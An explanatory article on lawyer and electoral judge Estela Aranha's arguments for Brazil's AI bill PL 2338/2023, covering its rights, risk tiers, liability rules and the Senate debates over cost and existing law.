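# Estela Aranha's positions on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

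## Who is Estela Aranha, and what is PL 2338/2023?

PL 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) on the use of artificial intelligence. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Federal Senate, introduced it in May 2023. The Senate passed a rewritten version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. The bill as introduced would ban a few uses of AI and attach extra duties to a longer list of risky ones. It would also give people affected by AI systems rights they could enforce in court.

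The bill's text came from a commission of 18 legal experts that the Senate set up in 2022. Estela Aranha, a lawyer who specialises in digital law and data protection, was a member. She later defended the bill while holding posts in the federal government, and now sits on Brazil's electoral court.

### Aranha's offices

Aranha studied law at the University of São Paulo. Amantéa (2026), in the newspaper profile *Quem é a ministra do TSE que provocou cancelamento do debate*, writes that she previously chaired the data protection commissions of the Rio de Janeiro bar and the national bar council. Amantéa places her career firmly in the progressive camp, noting that she worked as a lawyer for Lindbergh Farias, a Workers' Party (PT) politician, and publicly declared her vote for Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in 2022. She joined the Senate's commission that year, before Lula returned to the presidency.

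In 2023 Aranha joined the Ministry of Justice and Public Security under Flávio Dino, who is now a Supreme Court judge. Accounts of her title there differ. The Senate's record of a hearing on 26 October 2023 lists her as special adviser for digital rights, which fits the dates because the ministry had no digital-rights secretariat yet. Lula created one four days later through Presidência da República's *Decreto Nº 11.759, de 30 de outubro de 2023* (2023), and the new structure took effect on 27 November.

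According to the Secretaria Nacional de Direitos Digitais' *Relatório de Gestão 2024*, the secretariat had no staff or premises until March 2024, and a new secretary, Lílian Cintra de Melo, took charge on 8 March. Aranha can therefore have been secretary for at most a little over three months. Her exact start date is uncertain because the decree created the post but did not appoint anyone to it. Press accounts often include "national" in her title, but the secretariat's official name did not include the word until July 2025.

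One of them, the regional news site Amazonas Virtual, names her as both national secretary for digital rights and a member of the High-level Advisory Body on AI in an undated report on a gathering of judges and officials. The UN Secretary-General launched the advisory body, a group of experts, in October 2023.

Aranha then moved to the Presidency of the Republic as a special adviser on AI and international relations, and held that post when the Senate voted on the bill in December 2024. In February 2025, Amantéa writes, she became an adviser in the president's office at the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs Brazil's elections and rules on disputes about them. Lula appointed her to one of the court's seats for jurists that July, and she took office in August for a two-year term. She made her three main statements to the Senate on the bill before joining the court, on 26 October 2023,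 11 June 2024 and 3 December 2024.

The 2026 presidential campaign made her far better known than the AI bill had. She handled the registration of the candidacy of Flávio Bolsonaro, Lula's main opponent, and ordered Lula's campaign to withdraw advertising that linked Bolsonaro to crime. In October she wrote the decision that changed the rules of TV Globo's presidential debate, and the debate was cancelled as a result. On 26 November, Lucas Mendes (2026) reported in *Ministra do TSE relata ataques* that Aranha, still on the court, had publicly criticised her colleagues for failing to support her after insults and threats over her rulings.

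### The commission of jurists

By early 2022 the Senate had three AI bills before it. PL 5051/2019, by Senator Styvenson Valentim, and PL 872/2021, by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, had started there. The third, PL 21/2020 by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, was a bill of principles and guidelines that the Chamber had passed in September 2021. Aranha says she followed the subject in the Chamber from 2021 and sought an early meeting with the legislation's rapporteur, the legislator who reports on a bill and proposes changes to it.

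In *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022), published by the internet policy institute IRIS, a researcher at the institute called the Chamber's text a defective clone of other proposals, with no real legal content. The researcher thought this was deliberate, since fewer rules leave companies freer to follow private interests. The commission was more polite, and its rapporteur credited the Chamber with a pioneering effort that had brought internationally recognised principles into the debate.

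The Senate joined the three bills on 3 February 2022. Two weeks later, at Senator Eduardo Gomes's suggestion, Pacheco created the commission of jurists to draft a substitute text that would fully replace all three. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was its rapporteur and presented the draft.

The commission's membership drew complaints from the start. IRIS notes that Senate rules allowed only people with legal training, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, objected that the 18 members included no black or indigenous people and came from too few regions. The commission responded by holding public hearings, with twelve panels over four days in April and May 2022 and about 60 speakers, a quarter of them black. Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022),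 the chair's written speech, lists speakers from Google, Meta and the national industry confederation alongside academics and digital-rights groups. A two-day seminar in June included foreign specialists, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell and European Commission officials. The commission also received 102 written submissions and had the Senate's research staff study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries.

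The commission split the drafting among five subgroups, which dealt with concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk categories and impact assessment, innovation, and supervision. It approved its report on 1 December 2022 and handed it to Pacheco five days later. The report ran to more than 900 pages and included a draft law of a little over 40 articles.

Aranha contributed to the text, but the best evidence of her role does not link her to any particular article or idea. That evidence is Senado Federal's *Reunião 01/12/2022* (2022), the transcript of the meeting that approved the report. At the meeting, Schertel Mendes thanked the five subgroup coordinators (Danilo Doneda, Miriam Wimmer, Clara Iglesias Keller, Bruno Bioni and Mariana Valente) for producing chapters of the draft. She then thanked seven other members, including Aranha, for taking a very active part in the discussions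 and the drafting and for their many comments.

The rest of the public record adds little. Aranha does not speak in either of the commission's last two meetings. In Senado Federal's *Reunião 06/12/2022* (2022), the transcript of the closing session, Cueva says that members had argued intensely in internal meetings but said very little in public ones. Schertel Mendes called the report a collective work and said that the commission had agreed on the text unanimously. Since Aranha was one of the members who agreed to the draft, it is fair to treat her as having endorsed it as a whole, but the record does not support calling her its author.

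### The bill as introduced

Pacheco (2023) introduced the commission's work in the Senate as a bill of 45 articles, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*. Much like PL 21/2020, it opens with foundations and principles, including effective human supervision, non-discrimination and full compensation for harm (Articles 2 and 3). Unlike the earlier bill, it then sets out rights, duties and penalties that give those principles some force.

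The bill covers the development, implementation and use of AI throughout Brazil, by public bodies as well as companies (Articles 1 and 4). It defines an AI system as one that, with some degree of autonomy, infers how to reach given objectives and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence a real or virtual environment. The main duties fall on "suppliers", who develop a system for the market or for their own services, and "operators", who use one. Someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes does not count as an operator. The bill calls suppliers and operators "AI agents", a term that here means people and organisations, not autonomous software.

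The commission deliberately left some subjects out. Juliano Maranhão, another member, told the meeting of 1 December that the commission had concentrated on relations between suppliers, operators, users and the people affected. He said that jobs, the environment and public investment in AI would be matters for other policies.

**Rights.** Article 5 gives people affected by AI systems six rights:

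- to know beforehand that they are dealing with an AI system;
- to receive an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction;
- to contest decisions or predictions that have legal effects or significantly affect their interests;
- to human determination and participation in decisions, taking into account the context and the state of the technology;
- to non-discrimination and the correction of discriminatory bias;
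- to privacy and the protection of personal data.

Under the bill, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans would have to tell applicants, before they sign anything, that the process is automated, what categories of personal data it uses and what part humans play (Article 7). If the bank refused a loan, the applicant could ask for the main factors behind the refusal. The bank would have to give a free and comprehensible answer within 15 days, which it could extend once by another 15 (Article 8). The applicant could also contest the refusal and ask for a human to review it (Articles 9 and 10). The bank could avoid human review only by proving it impossible, and would then have to re-examine the case in some other effective way. Where a decision could endanger life or have effects that are hard to reverse, Article 11 requires a human to make the final determination.

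Under the bill's risk-based approach, the duties of suppliers and operators depend on how risky a system is, but the list of rights does not. Before putting any system on the market or into service, its supplier would have to assess its risk tier and keep a record of the result (Article 13). The supervisory authority could overrule that classification.

The top tier, excessive risk, contains the bans. Article 14 prohibits systems that use subliminal techniques to lead people into harmful behaviour, and systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups, such as children or people with disabilities, to do the same. It also prohibits public authorities from scoring people on their social behaviour or personality to decide, illegitimately or disproportionately, who gets access to goods, services and public policies. The same part of the bill restricts continuous remote biometric identification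 in public spaces, such as live facial recognition by the police, but does not ban it outright. Article 15 would allow it for public security only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation, in three situations: prosecuting crimes that carry a maximum sentence of more than two years, searching for victims or missing people, and catching offenders in the act.

The second tier is high risk, where the bill permits use under stricter conditions. Article 17 lists fourteen purposes, including credit scoring, hiring and managing workers, school admissions, access to essential services, health care, the courts, border control and several kinds of police work. Schertel Mendes explained that the commission wanted a definite list so that suppliers could tell whether it covered them. After public consultation, the authority could add to the list using criteria such as the number of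 people affected and whether the harm is reversible (Article 18).

A system's tier thus depends on what someone uses it for. That works well for a credit-scoring tool, but less clearly for a model that can do many things. The commission approved its draft the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the bill as introduced has only one paragraph on general-purpose systems. That paragraph requires suppliers to consider the systems' intended applications when they assess risk.

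**Impact assessments.** All systems would need basic measures on transparency, data management and security (Article 19). High-risk systems would also need technical documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests and human supervisors able to override or stop them (Article 20). They would also have to undergo an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of how a system may affect people's rights and of the measures taken against harm (Articles 22 to 26).

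The assessment would have four stages: preparation, identifying the risks, reducing them and monitoring. Assessors would need technical, scientific and legal knowledge and would have to be functionally independent. They would record the system's benefits, its foreseeable risks, the likelihood and severity of harm, the number of people it could affect, test results, and the risk that remains after mitigation. For systems whose effects may be irreversible, they would have to weigh even incomplete or speculative evidence. The assessment would continue for as long as the system is in use, and its conclusions would go into a public database, minus trade secrets (Article 43).

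**Liability.** Suppliers and operators would have to compensate fully for the harm they cause, however autonomous the system (Article 27). For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, they would be strictly liable for their share in the damage, so the victim would not need to prove fault. For other systems, the bill would presume fault unless the supplier or operator disproved it. They would not be liable if they showed that they did not circulate, use or profit from the system, or that the harm came solely from the victim, a third party or an outside event beyond their control (Article 28). Consumer cases would stay under the Consumer Defence Code (Article 29).

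**Supervision and penalties.** The bill lets the executive choose the supervising authority (Article 32). That authority would be the central body for applying the law and would coordinate with sector regulators (Articles 33 and 34). It could authorise regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under supervision, and it could issue warnings, suspend a system or forbid the use of certain databases. Fines could reach R$50 million per infraction, but for private companies they could not exceed 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year (Article 36). A company that developed, supplied or used a prohibited system would face at least a fine and a full or partial suspension of its activities. The law would take effect one year after publication (Article 45).

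## Why did Aranha want rights as well as risk tiers?

Aranha wanted rights as well as risk tiers mainly because she thought Brazilian law lacked protections that people in the European Union already had. She made this argument on 26 October 2023 at a public hearing of the CTIA, the temporary Senate committee that rewrote the bill. The transcript is Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). Aranha attended as an adviser to the Ministry of Justice, but she spoke of the commission of jurists as "we" and explained its choices as an insider.

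### From principles to binding rules

Marcela Mattiuzzo, speaking for Ibrac, an institute that studies competition, consumer and trade law, opened the hearing by describing two camps. One wanted a law based on principles for now, because Brazil did not yet have a well-developed AI strategy. The other wanted specific rights and duties that would steer how the technology develops. She placed PL 21/2020, the Chamber's earlier bill, in the first camp and PL 2338/2023 in the second.

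Aranha sided with the second camp. She said that everyone more or less accepts the principles, among them human rights, democracy, non-discrimination, transparency and human autonomy. The hard part was turning them into mandatory requirements for developing and using AI. Agreeing on the principles does not settle those requirements, because courts in different countries interpret the same principle differently. Her example was freedom of expression in American, European and Brazilian courts.

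Aranha wanted a general law to guarantee fundamental values in every sector, with more detailed and flexible rules beneath it and self-regulation alongside.

Rodrigo Badaró, a member of the national council that oversees public prosecutors, doubted that new principles were needed. He said the Constitution already contained them and that it might be better to interpret them for the new technology. That is a fair point about principles, but it does not show that the bill's rights are unnecessary. Article 8 of the bill sets the number of days a bank has to explain a refused loan, which the constitutional guarantee of equality does not do.

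The commission had therefore chosen what Aranha called a mixed approach, which combines risk tiers with enforceable rights for the people affected. The commission had designed this approach collectively before Aranha defended it in public. Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, presented it in December 2022 at a meeting recorded in Senado Federal's *Comissão de Juristas responsável por subsidiar elaboração de substitutivo sobre inteligência artificial* (2022). She named three pillars: a list of rights, a grading of risks, and governance measures for companies.

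### The comparison with Europe

When Aranha testified, the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, which also sorts uses of AI by risk. She said the Act contained no rights for individuals, but that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gave them many, including the right to human review. Brazil had no comparable set of rights, so the commission had to create them in the AI bill.

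Her account of the GDPR is sound. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company relies on a contract or consent to make such decisions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

Her account of Brazil was too sweeping. Article 20 of the LGPD, Brazil's 2018 general data protection law, lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, including decisions that profile them for work or credit. On request, the company must also explain its criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets. If it withholds the explanation to protect trade secrets, the data protection authority (ANPD) may audit the system for discrimination.

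Article 20 does not guarantee a human reviewer. The law did when it was enacted in 2018, but a provisional measure removed the guarantee that December. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, arguing in part that it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable, and Congress let the veto stand. A Brazilian company can therefore answer a request for review by running the case through another automated system. The veto supports Aranha's comparison better than anything she told the senators, but she mentioned neither it nor Article 20.

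Article 20 is also narrow because it covers only decisions that involve no human. If a manager approves every rejection the software suggests, the company can argue that the article does not apply. Pacheco's bill avoids this problem by also covering recommendations and predictions. A company explaining an outcome under the bill's Article 8 would have to state how much the system contributed to it.

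Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a professor at the University of São Paulo, also noticed how close the bill was to data protection law. She objected that parts of it read like a chapter missing from the LGPD, although AI is a much larger subject than data protection. Aranha did not explain why lawmakers shouldn't just amend the LGPD if the gap was there. One answer is that an amended Article 20 would still protect people only as the subjects of personal data, while the AI bill protects anyone whom a system affects.

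Aranha's description of the European approach fits the European Commission's original proposal of 2021 better than the final AI Act, adopted in June 2024. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add rights for individuals, and the final Act kept some of them. Article 85 lets anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system for a decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies only where other EU law does not already grant it.

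European lawmakers thus added rights to the AI Act even though they already had the GDPR. This weakens Aranha's claim that data protection law had made such rights unnecessary in Europe, but it supports her broader argument for putting them in an AI law. But the European right to an explanation is much narrower than the Brazilian one because it depends on the system's risk tier.

### The rights she named

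Aranha went through the rights quickly and tied most of them to an older legal value. The table matches them to the bill as introduced.

| Right | Value Aranha linked it to | Articles | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior information | Free development of the personality; cognitive liberty | 5 (I), 7 | Any AI system that affects the person |
| Explanation | Due process; human autonomy | 5 (II), 8 | Any decision, recommendation or prediction |
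| Contesting a decision | Due process; human autonomy | 5 (III), 9 | Outcomes with relevant legal effects or a significant impact |
| Non-discrimination and correction of bias | Equality | 5 (V), 12 | Any decision, recommendation or prediction |
| Reasonable inference | None named | 9, § 2 | Outcomes based on discriminatory, unreasonable or bad-faith inferences |

Cognitive liberty is roughly a person's freedom to form their own thoughts and choices. Prior information supports it because people cannot allow for a system's influence on them if they do not know it is there. Due process is more familiar from the courts, where a party learns the case against them and can answer it. The bill extends this to automated decisions in Article 8, which requires the explanation to include how the person can contest the decision.

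Aranha's main concern about discrimination was disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. She said machine learning itself produces bias, which tends to appear unless someone acts against it. As Mattiuzzo had already explained, developers trained many facial recognition systems mostly on pictures of white Western men, so the systems failed to recognise black people or mistook them for someone else.

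The bill treats disparate impact as indirect discrimination, which Article 4 defines as a disadvantage to a specific group from an apparently neutral rule, practice or criterion, unless there is a reasonable and legitimate justification. Article 12 prohibits systems that "may" lead to direct, indirect, illegal or abusive discrimination. If Aranha was right that machine learning tends towards bias, that wording could cover a great many systems. The exception for justified distinctions is therefore important, and companies and regulators would probably argue over it case by case.

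The right to reasonable inference, the least familiar of the five, covers the conclusions that a system draws about someone from data. Aranha said that people need protection when a conclusion rests on unsuitable or abusive data, when the method is imprecise or statistically unreliable, or when the system takes too little account of the individual. She reasoned that machine learning deals in probabilities, so the quality of a decision depends on the quality of the statistics behind it.

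Mattiuzzo's talk included a well-known example of a spurious correlation. Between 1999 and 2009, the number of people who drowned after falling into swimming pools rose and fell with the number of films Nicolas Cage appeared in. A person sees at once that this is a coincidence, but an AI system may treat the two as related.

An inference can also be unfair when all the data are correct. In the plenary debate of 11 June 2024, Senator Carlos Viana, who chaired the CTIA, gave the example of someone who might struggle to get a loan because an AI system finds that their relatives are behind on their debts (Senado Federal, *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2024). A right to correct wrong data would not help this applicant, but the right that Aranha described might, because the assessment is based on other people's behaviour.

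Her three grounds follow Article 9, § 2 almost word for word, but she called the provision a right to reasonable inference, which is not among the rights listed in Article 5. The bill makes bad inferences a ground for contesting a decision, and it is unclear whether the decision must also have a significant effect. Under § 2, the right to contest "also" covers decisions based on such inferences, which could either extend the right to minor cases or spell out what it already includes.

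Aranha did not discuss the right to human determination and participation in decisions, beyond mentioning that Europeans already had human review. That right later drew the sharpest criticism.

### Aranha's example of the platform worker

Aranha illustrated what transparency should mean with work in which an algorithm has practically replaced the employment contract and sets the rules for hiring, pay and dismissal. She said those rules must be transparent and workers must know what they will earn for a given job. She said this should apply even to people outside the CLT, Brazil's labour code, because what they do is still work and should be decent.

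Cynthia Picolo, director of the research organisation Lapin, told the hearing that a survey published the day before had counted 1.5 million people in Brazil working through digital platforms and apps in 2022. She described how Uber's system rates drivers and assigns rides according to availability, location and other factors.

Suppose a ride-hailing company uses one system to assign rides, set fares and close the accounts of drivers with poor ratings. The system would be high risk under Article 17, because its list of high-risk uses includes assigning tasks, evaluating performance and ending work contracts, and extends to access to self-employment. A separate system that only set fares would be harder to classify because the list does not include pay, even though pay was central to Aranha's example.

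The high-risk tier would give the company extra duties, including record-keeping, testing and human supervision, and make it strictly liable, whether or not any driver complains. It would also have to check its data for bias (Article 20) and share its impact assessment with the authority (Article 22).

If the company closed the account, the rights would let the driver demand an explanation, contest the decision and request human review, much like an applicant refused a bank loan. The driver could also have mistakes in the data corrected. Article 11 might require a human to make the final decision, if losing the account counts as an effect that is hard to reverse.

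The two sets of duties depend on each other. Article 20 requires technical measures that make a high-risk system's results explainable, and without them the company might have nothing useful to tell the driver. The rights protect against wrong classification, because a driver would keep the right to an explanation even if the supplier had put its system in too low a tier.

The bill still does not give workers everything Aranha said they must have. No article requires the company to state the pay for a ride before the driver accepts it. Article 7 entitles people to a general description of the system and its consequences, and Article 8 entitles them to an explanation on request.

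Picolo wanted to go further and give workers a say in setting the system's parameters, perhaps through a council. The bill's closest provisions are its rules on impact assessments. The authority could require companies to involve affected groups in preparing the assessments, and companies would have to consult interested parties when updating them.

### Do uniform rights clash with the risk tiers?

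Mattiuzzo supported risk-based regulation and did not oppose rights as such. She objected that the bill gave people the same rights whatever a system's risk, and offered no guidance on adapting those rights to different levels of risk.

Aranha had read the commission's intention correctly. Schertel Mendes had said that the rights apply to anyone a system affects, regardless of the system's risk grade. The bill does not define "affected persons". Carlos Affonso de Souza, speaking for the internet companies' association Abranet, said it is odd to write about them as if they were exceptional, because AI will soon affect everyone several times a day.

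Aranha, who spoke after Mattiuzzo, answered that rights are general by nature and apply whatever the level of risk. She said the responsibility that comes with them should vary with the level of impact and risk, and with whether the effect is legal or significant. Transparency, for instance, means different things in different systems.

According to the bill's explanatory statement, people have basic rights to information and transparency wherever they interact with machines, and stronger rights when the effects are serious, including the rights to contest a decision and obtain human intervention.

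Articles 9 and 10 support her view. They let people contest an outcome and ask for human review only if it has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. This test is separate from the risk tiers because it depends on how the outcome affected one person, while the tier depends on the system's purpose. For example, Article 17 does not name car insurance among the high-risk uses, but someone denied cover by an insurer's system might still be able to contest the refusal because of its effect on them.

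Articles 7 and 8, by contrast, have no such threshold. Leonardo Parentoni, a law professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, gave the hearing the test case of a phone's voice assistant that recommends a nearby restaurant because the restaurant has paid the phone's maker. He thought the law should not regulate such systems, since the user still decides where to eat.

Under Article 8, the user could demand an explanation of the recommendation, including the data processed, their source and the criteria. The company would face the same deadline as it would for a driver who had lost their livelihood. A short answer might be enough for the restaurant recommendation, and the supervisory authority could write simpler procedures. But the bill expressly mentions lighter terms only for small companies and start-ups, and a small company can run a dangerous system. Mattiuzzo's objection therefore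 holds for information and explanation, because Aranha described a duty that grows with impact and these two articles do not specify how it should grow.

The right against discrimination needs no such scale. Nobody at the hearing suggested that a low-risk system should be free to discriminate.

Rony Vainzof, a lawyer speaking for the São Paulo trade federation Fecomercio, raised a related objection in the debate of 11 June 2024. He said the substitute text that the CTIA's rapporteur had just presented gave people a right to human determination and participation in the decisions of any AI system, whatever its risk. He argued that this contradicted the logic of risk-based regulation, because most systems pose no great risk, yet their operators would have to involve humans or face mass litigation. He asked the senators to delete the provision.

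The objection is weaker against the 2023 text. Article 5 grants the right to human participation in equally broad terms, but it makes all the rights subject to the conditions in the rest of the chapter. Articles 10 and 11 reserve human involvement for outcomes with serious effects. The chapter as a whole therefore does not require human involvement in every restaurant recommendation, although a company that read only Article 5 might well fear that it did.

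Aranha spoke immediately after Vainzof and could have made this point. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, she praised regulation that is adjusted to risk and protects rights, then turned to discrimination in credit scoring without answering him.

A threshold in Article 8 like the one in Article 86 of the EU's Act would have brought the bill closer to her own description of it. But it could also have denied explanations to people who need them. A driver whose app quietly offers fewer rides, for example, may need the explanation to find out that anything significant has happened.

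## How did Aranha answer those who wanted to wait or regulate less?

Aranha gave her fullest answer in the plenary debate of 11 June 2024, four days after Eduardo Gomes presented his substitute text. She argued that it was not too early to regulate, that good rules would help the market for AI, and that without a law opaque systems would spread through public services and credit. She had left the Ministry of Justice by then, and in the Senado Federal's transcript the chair introduces her as a lawyer and a member of the UN advisory body, so her speech is better evidence of her own views than of the government's.

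### Was it too early?

Dora Kaufman, an AI specialist, asked the senators for more time. She thought the substitute was much better than the first version but not ready for a vote. In her view, the rights of affected people were still so vague that they could lead to a flood of lawsuits, and it was unclear who would serve as the central authority. She also thought the duties for high-risk systems were complex and expensive enough to favour large companies.

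Gomes agreed that the text needed adjusting but saw no reason to stop. The senators could improve it in committee and again in plenary, and the Chamber could then revise it. In his experience, bills held back until everyone agrees stay shelved.

Aranha said she would have understood the objection five years earlier. Generative AI was still in its infancy but was already affecting the creative industries. She warned that within a year the damage to that whole sector and to authors' rights could be overwhelming and irreversible. She added that the debate was mature after three years in Congress.

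The point about irreversible harm is the better answer to Kaufman, who was criticizing the quality of the text, not how long people had discussed it. But copyright is an awkward example for someone defending a general AI law, because a senator could believe everything Aranha said about authors and still prefer a short copyright reform. Vainzof, the lawyer for the trade federation Fecomercio, accepted that Brazil needed to update its copyright law and regulate harmful deepfakes, but he wanted to deal with such problems one at a time, as the electoral court had recently done with deepfakes in campaigns.

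Marcelo Almeida of Abes, the software companies' association, did not want the AI bill to deal with copyright. He feared its new rules would disrupt existing commercial arrangements, including translation tools that bring books to more readers. He suggested leaving copyright to intellectual property law, as Gomes had agreed to leave civil liability to existing law.

Dalton Morato, who represented publishers and authors, spoke after Aranha and shared her sense of urgency. He said technology companies were already copying Brazilian works without permission or payment. He wanted tighter limits on the substitute's exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections of works. Aranha did not discuss the copyright clauses, so her speech does not show which version she preferred.

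### Would the rules put off investors?

Almeida's main complaint was that the bill did too little for innovation. He said it had grown from the ten articles of PL 21/2020 to 74, of which 95% dealt with rights, duties and obligations and only 5% with innovation and development. He also said that Brazil had the world's eighth-largest economy but ranked 33rd in AI, partly because of excessive regulation. He and Vainzof cited an opinion in which the federal audit court (TCU) warned that this kind of approach could hold back Brazilian technology and raise barriers for start-ups.

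Aranha argued that regulation and development do not conflict. In her view, buyers, investors and the people affected by a product have more reason to trust it if it has to follow known rules.

This is plausible where buyers cannot judge a product themselves. A hospital that cannot test a diagnostic system might buy one sooner if the law made the supplier test it. But the extra trust has to be worth more than the cost of compliance, and Aranha offered no evidence on either for the AI market as a whole. By 3 December 2024, when she was back in government, she was more combative. According to the Senado Federal's transcript of a hearing that day, she described the claim that liability would halt technology as a story the industry tells. She said there was plenty of evidence against it but cited none.

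Vainzof said that in 2021 the expected cost of complying with the EU's AI Act was 31 billion euros, which could cut investment in AI by almost 20%. He added that a small company using high-risk AI might pay more than 400,000 euros and lose 40% of its revenue.

Vainzof did not name a source, but his main figures match those in Mueller's 2021 report *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank. Mueller's estimate of 31 billion euros was for the European Commission's first draft of the Act and covered five years, a period Vainzof did not mention.

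The estimate had been disputed since it appeared. Mueller took its data from a study that the research institute CEPS and two partners had carried out for the Commission. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the result "grossly exaggerates" the cost. The study had estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system. Mueller had apparently applied that percentage to all investment in AI, although CEPS assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high risk. Applying it to only 10% of investment gives roughly 3 billion euros over five years. By CEPS's reasoning, even this would be too high, because the full 17% applies only to companies that do none of the required work already.

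Mueller stood by the estimate. He told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that the sectors on the high-risk list made up as much as 35% of the European economy. A Commission official answered that not every AI system in a listed sector is high risk. CEPS made the same point, citing education, where the draft covered only systems that assess students or decide who gets a place.

The figure for small companies has problems too. CEPS had estimated that a new quality management system would cost between 193,000 and 330,000 euros to set up, plus 71,400 euros a year to maintain. Mueller probably added 330,000 and 71,400 to reach his maximum of 400,000, which Vainzof turned into a minimum. The 40% fall in revenue also looks like a mistake. Mueller's definition of a small business allows a turnover of up to 10 million euros, and 400,000 euros is 4% of that. It would be 40% of the company's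 profit at a profit margin of 10%.

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, has since estimated that compliance with the final Act still costs 3.3 billion euros a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Over five years, that comes to about half of Mueller's total.

None of these numbers applies directly to Brazil. CEPS's correction works because the EU reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Vainzof pointed out that the Brazilian text went further than the EU by requiring a preliminary risk assessment of every system and giving users rights regardless of risk. Those duties would probably cost much less per system, but they would apply to many more companies. His concern about cost is therefore better founded than the figure he cited for it.

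Aranha did not challenge the figure. Her only argument about cost concerned the financial sector. She said banks and similar firms already spend a great deal on complying with Central Bank and National Monetary Council rules, so checking their algorithms for discrimination would add only a very small percentage and would not keep new competitors out. She gave no numbers, and the argument does not apply to a start-up in a sector with few rules.

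### Did existing law already cover the harms?

Vainzof asked the senators what existing law failed to protect. He went through the likely harms and named the statutes that already applied:

- The LGPD covers discriminatory bias when personal data are involved.
- The LGPD, the Civil Code and the Child and Adolescent Statute cover the unauthorised use of children's data and images.
- The Consumer Defence Code and the Civil Code, again with the LGPD, cover a lack of transparency towards users.
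- The Consumer Defence Code, the Civil Code and the internet law of 2014 (Marco Civil da Internet) cover an AI system's errors and inventions.

He preferred the British model, in which existing regulators apply five common principles within their own fields.

Aranha answered by describing what she expected without a new law, rather than by going through the listed statutes. She expected an unregulated market in decision-making software, with little transparency. Courts, police forces, schools, hospitals, social services and lenders would buy these tools without enough regard for biased or mistaken results.

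Her examples show that Vainzof's list works best for consumers. The Consumer Defence Code helps a bank's customer but not a suspect whom the police have picked out with facial recognition. The LGPD does not cover the suspect either, because its Article 4 leaves data processing solely for public security or criminal investigation to a separate law, which Congress had not passed.

Pablo Nunes, a researcher on public security, had said in the same debate that his project knew of at least 17 wrongful detentions in Brazil involving facial recognition, mostly of black people. These cases support Aranha's claim about policing, though Nunes also thought the substitute allowed the police too many exceptions. A law with wide exceptions could authorise the practice that worried her.

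For private companies, the disagreement is more about timing. The laws on Vainzof's list mostly help people after they discover that something has gone wrong. Aranha stressed that algorithmic discrimination is often hard to see, which is a reason to make companies look for it before anyone complains.

She applied this to credit scoring, the subject of the longest part of her speech. Lenders sorted people by statistical risk long before modern AI, and she said this practice already produces cumulative disadvantage. Someone from a poorer group gets worse credit terms, which leaves them poorer and lowers their next score. She argued that economic inequality in Brazil rests on inequalities of race and gender, so a score that looks neutral can reinforce all three.

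After talking to the Ministry of Finance, Aranha proposed an article requiring banks, similar institutions and credit bureaus to assess their scoring algorithms for discrimination and act on what they find. She recognised that classifying credit scoring as high risk would have other consequences, including for liability, and seemed willing to drop that classification if the assessment requirement stayed. This position was weaker than the 2023 bill, which listed credit scoring as high risk.

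Aranha also mentioned a 1974 American law that bars lenders from using sex, race, marital status, nationality or religion in credit scores, so regulating automated scoring is not new. But the law is about credit, so Vainzof could have cited it as an example of the sector-by-sector regulation he wanted.

### Could a law keep up with the technology?

Senator Marcos Pontes, who had chaired most of the CTIA's hearings, feared that a detailed law would be obsolete the day after it took effect, and that the country would be stuck with it until Congress amended it, which takes a long time. He said facial recognition, for example, might deserve a high-risk label now because it makes more mistakes with black people, but a lower one once it improves. He wanted a way to change the classifications quickly, drawing on what the sector regulators know.

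Gomes wanted a law that was precise, minimalist and "living", and he told the CTIA that the subject could change completely between one meeting and the next. In June 2024 Aranha said only that the bill's model was "granular" and agile enough to follow the technology, but she had explained the idea in October 2023, after Gomes spoke.

According to the Senado Federal's transcript of that hearing, Aranha answered that the law should stay general and leave the detail to sector rules and self-regulation, because sectors have their own language, values and technical standards. The health regulator, for instance, could revise its tests for diagnostic software without Congress reopening the general law.

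She and the critics were fairly close on this point. Kaufman and Vainzof both praised the substitute for giving sector regulators a larger role, and Kaufman thought it almost impossible to settle the details in a general law. But Vainzof opposed adding a layer of duties and penalties on top of sector regulation, because he feared that companies would face two punishments for the same conduct.

The division of labour only partly solves Pontes's problem. The 2023 bill let the authority add new uses to the high-risk list, but his example required moving one to a lower risk category. Definitions, bans and individual rights would also remain in the statute, where only Congress could change them.

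Ana Paula Bialer, a lawyer specialising in digital law, said at the June debate that the criteria for adding high-risk uses were too vague. One of them was large-scale use, which she said describes almost all AI. Regulators need some discretion to respond to new systems, but more discretion makes it harder for companies to know which duties they will face. Aranha did not say how much discretion she would give regulators.

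### What the rest of the world was doing

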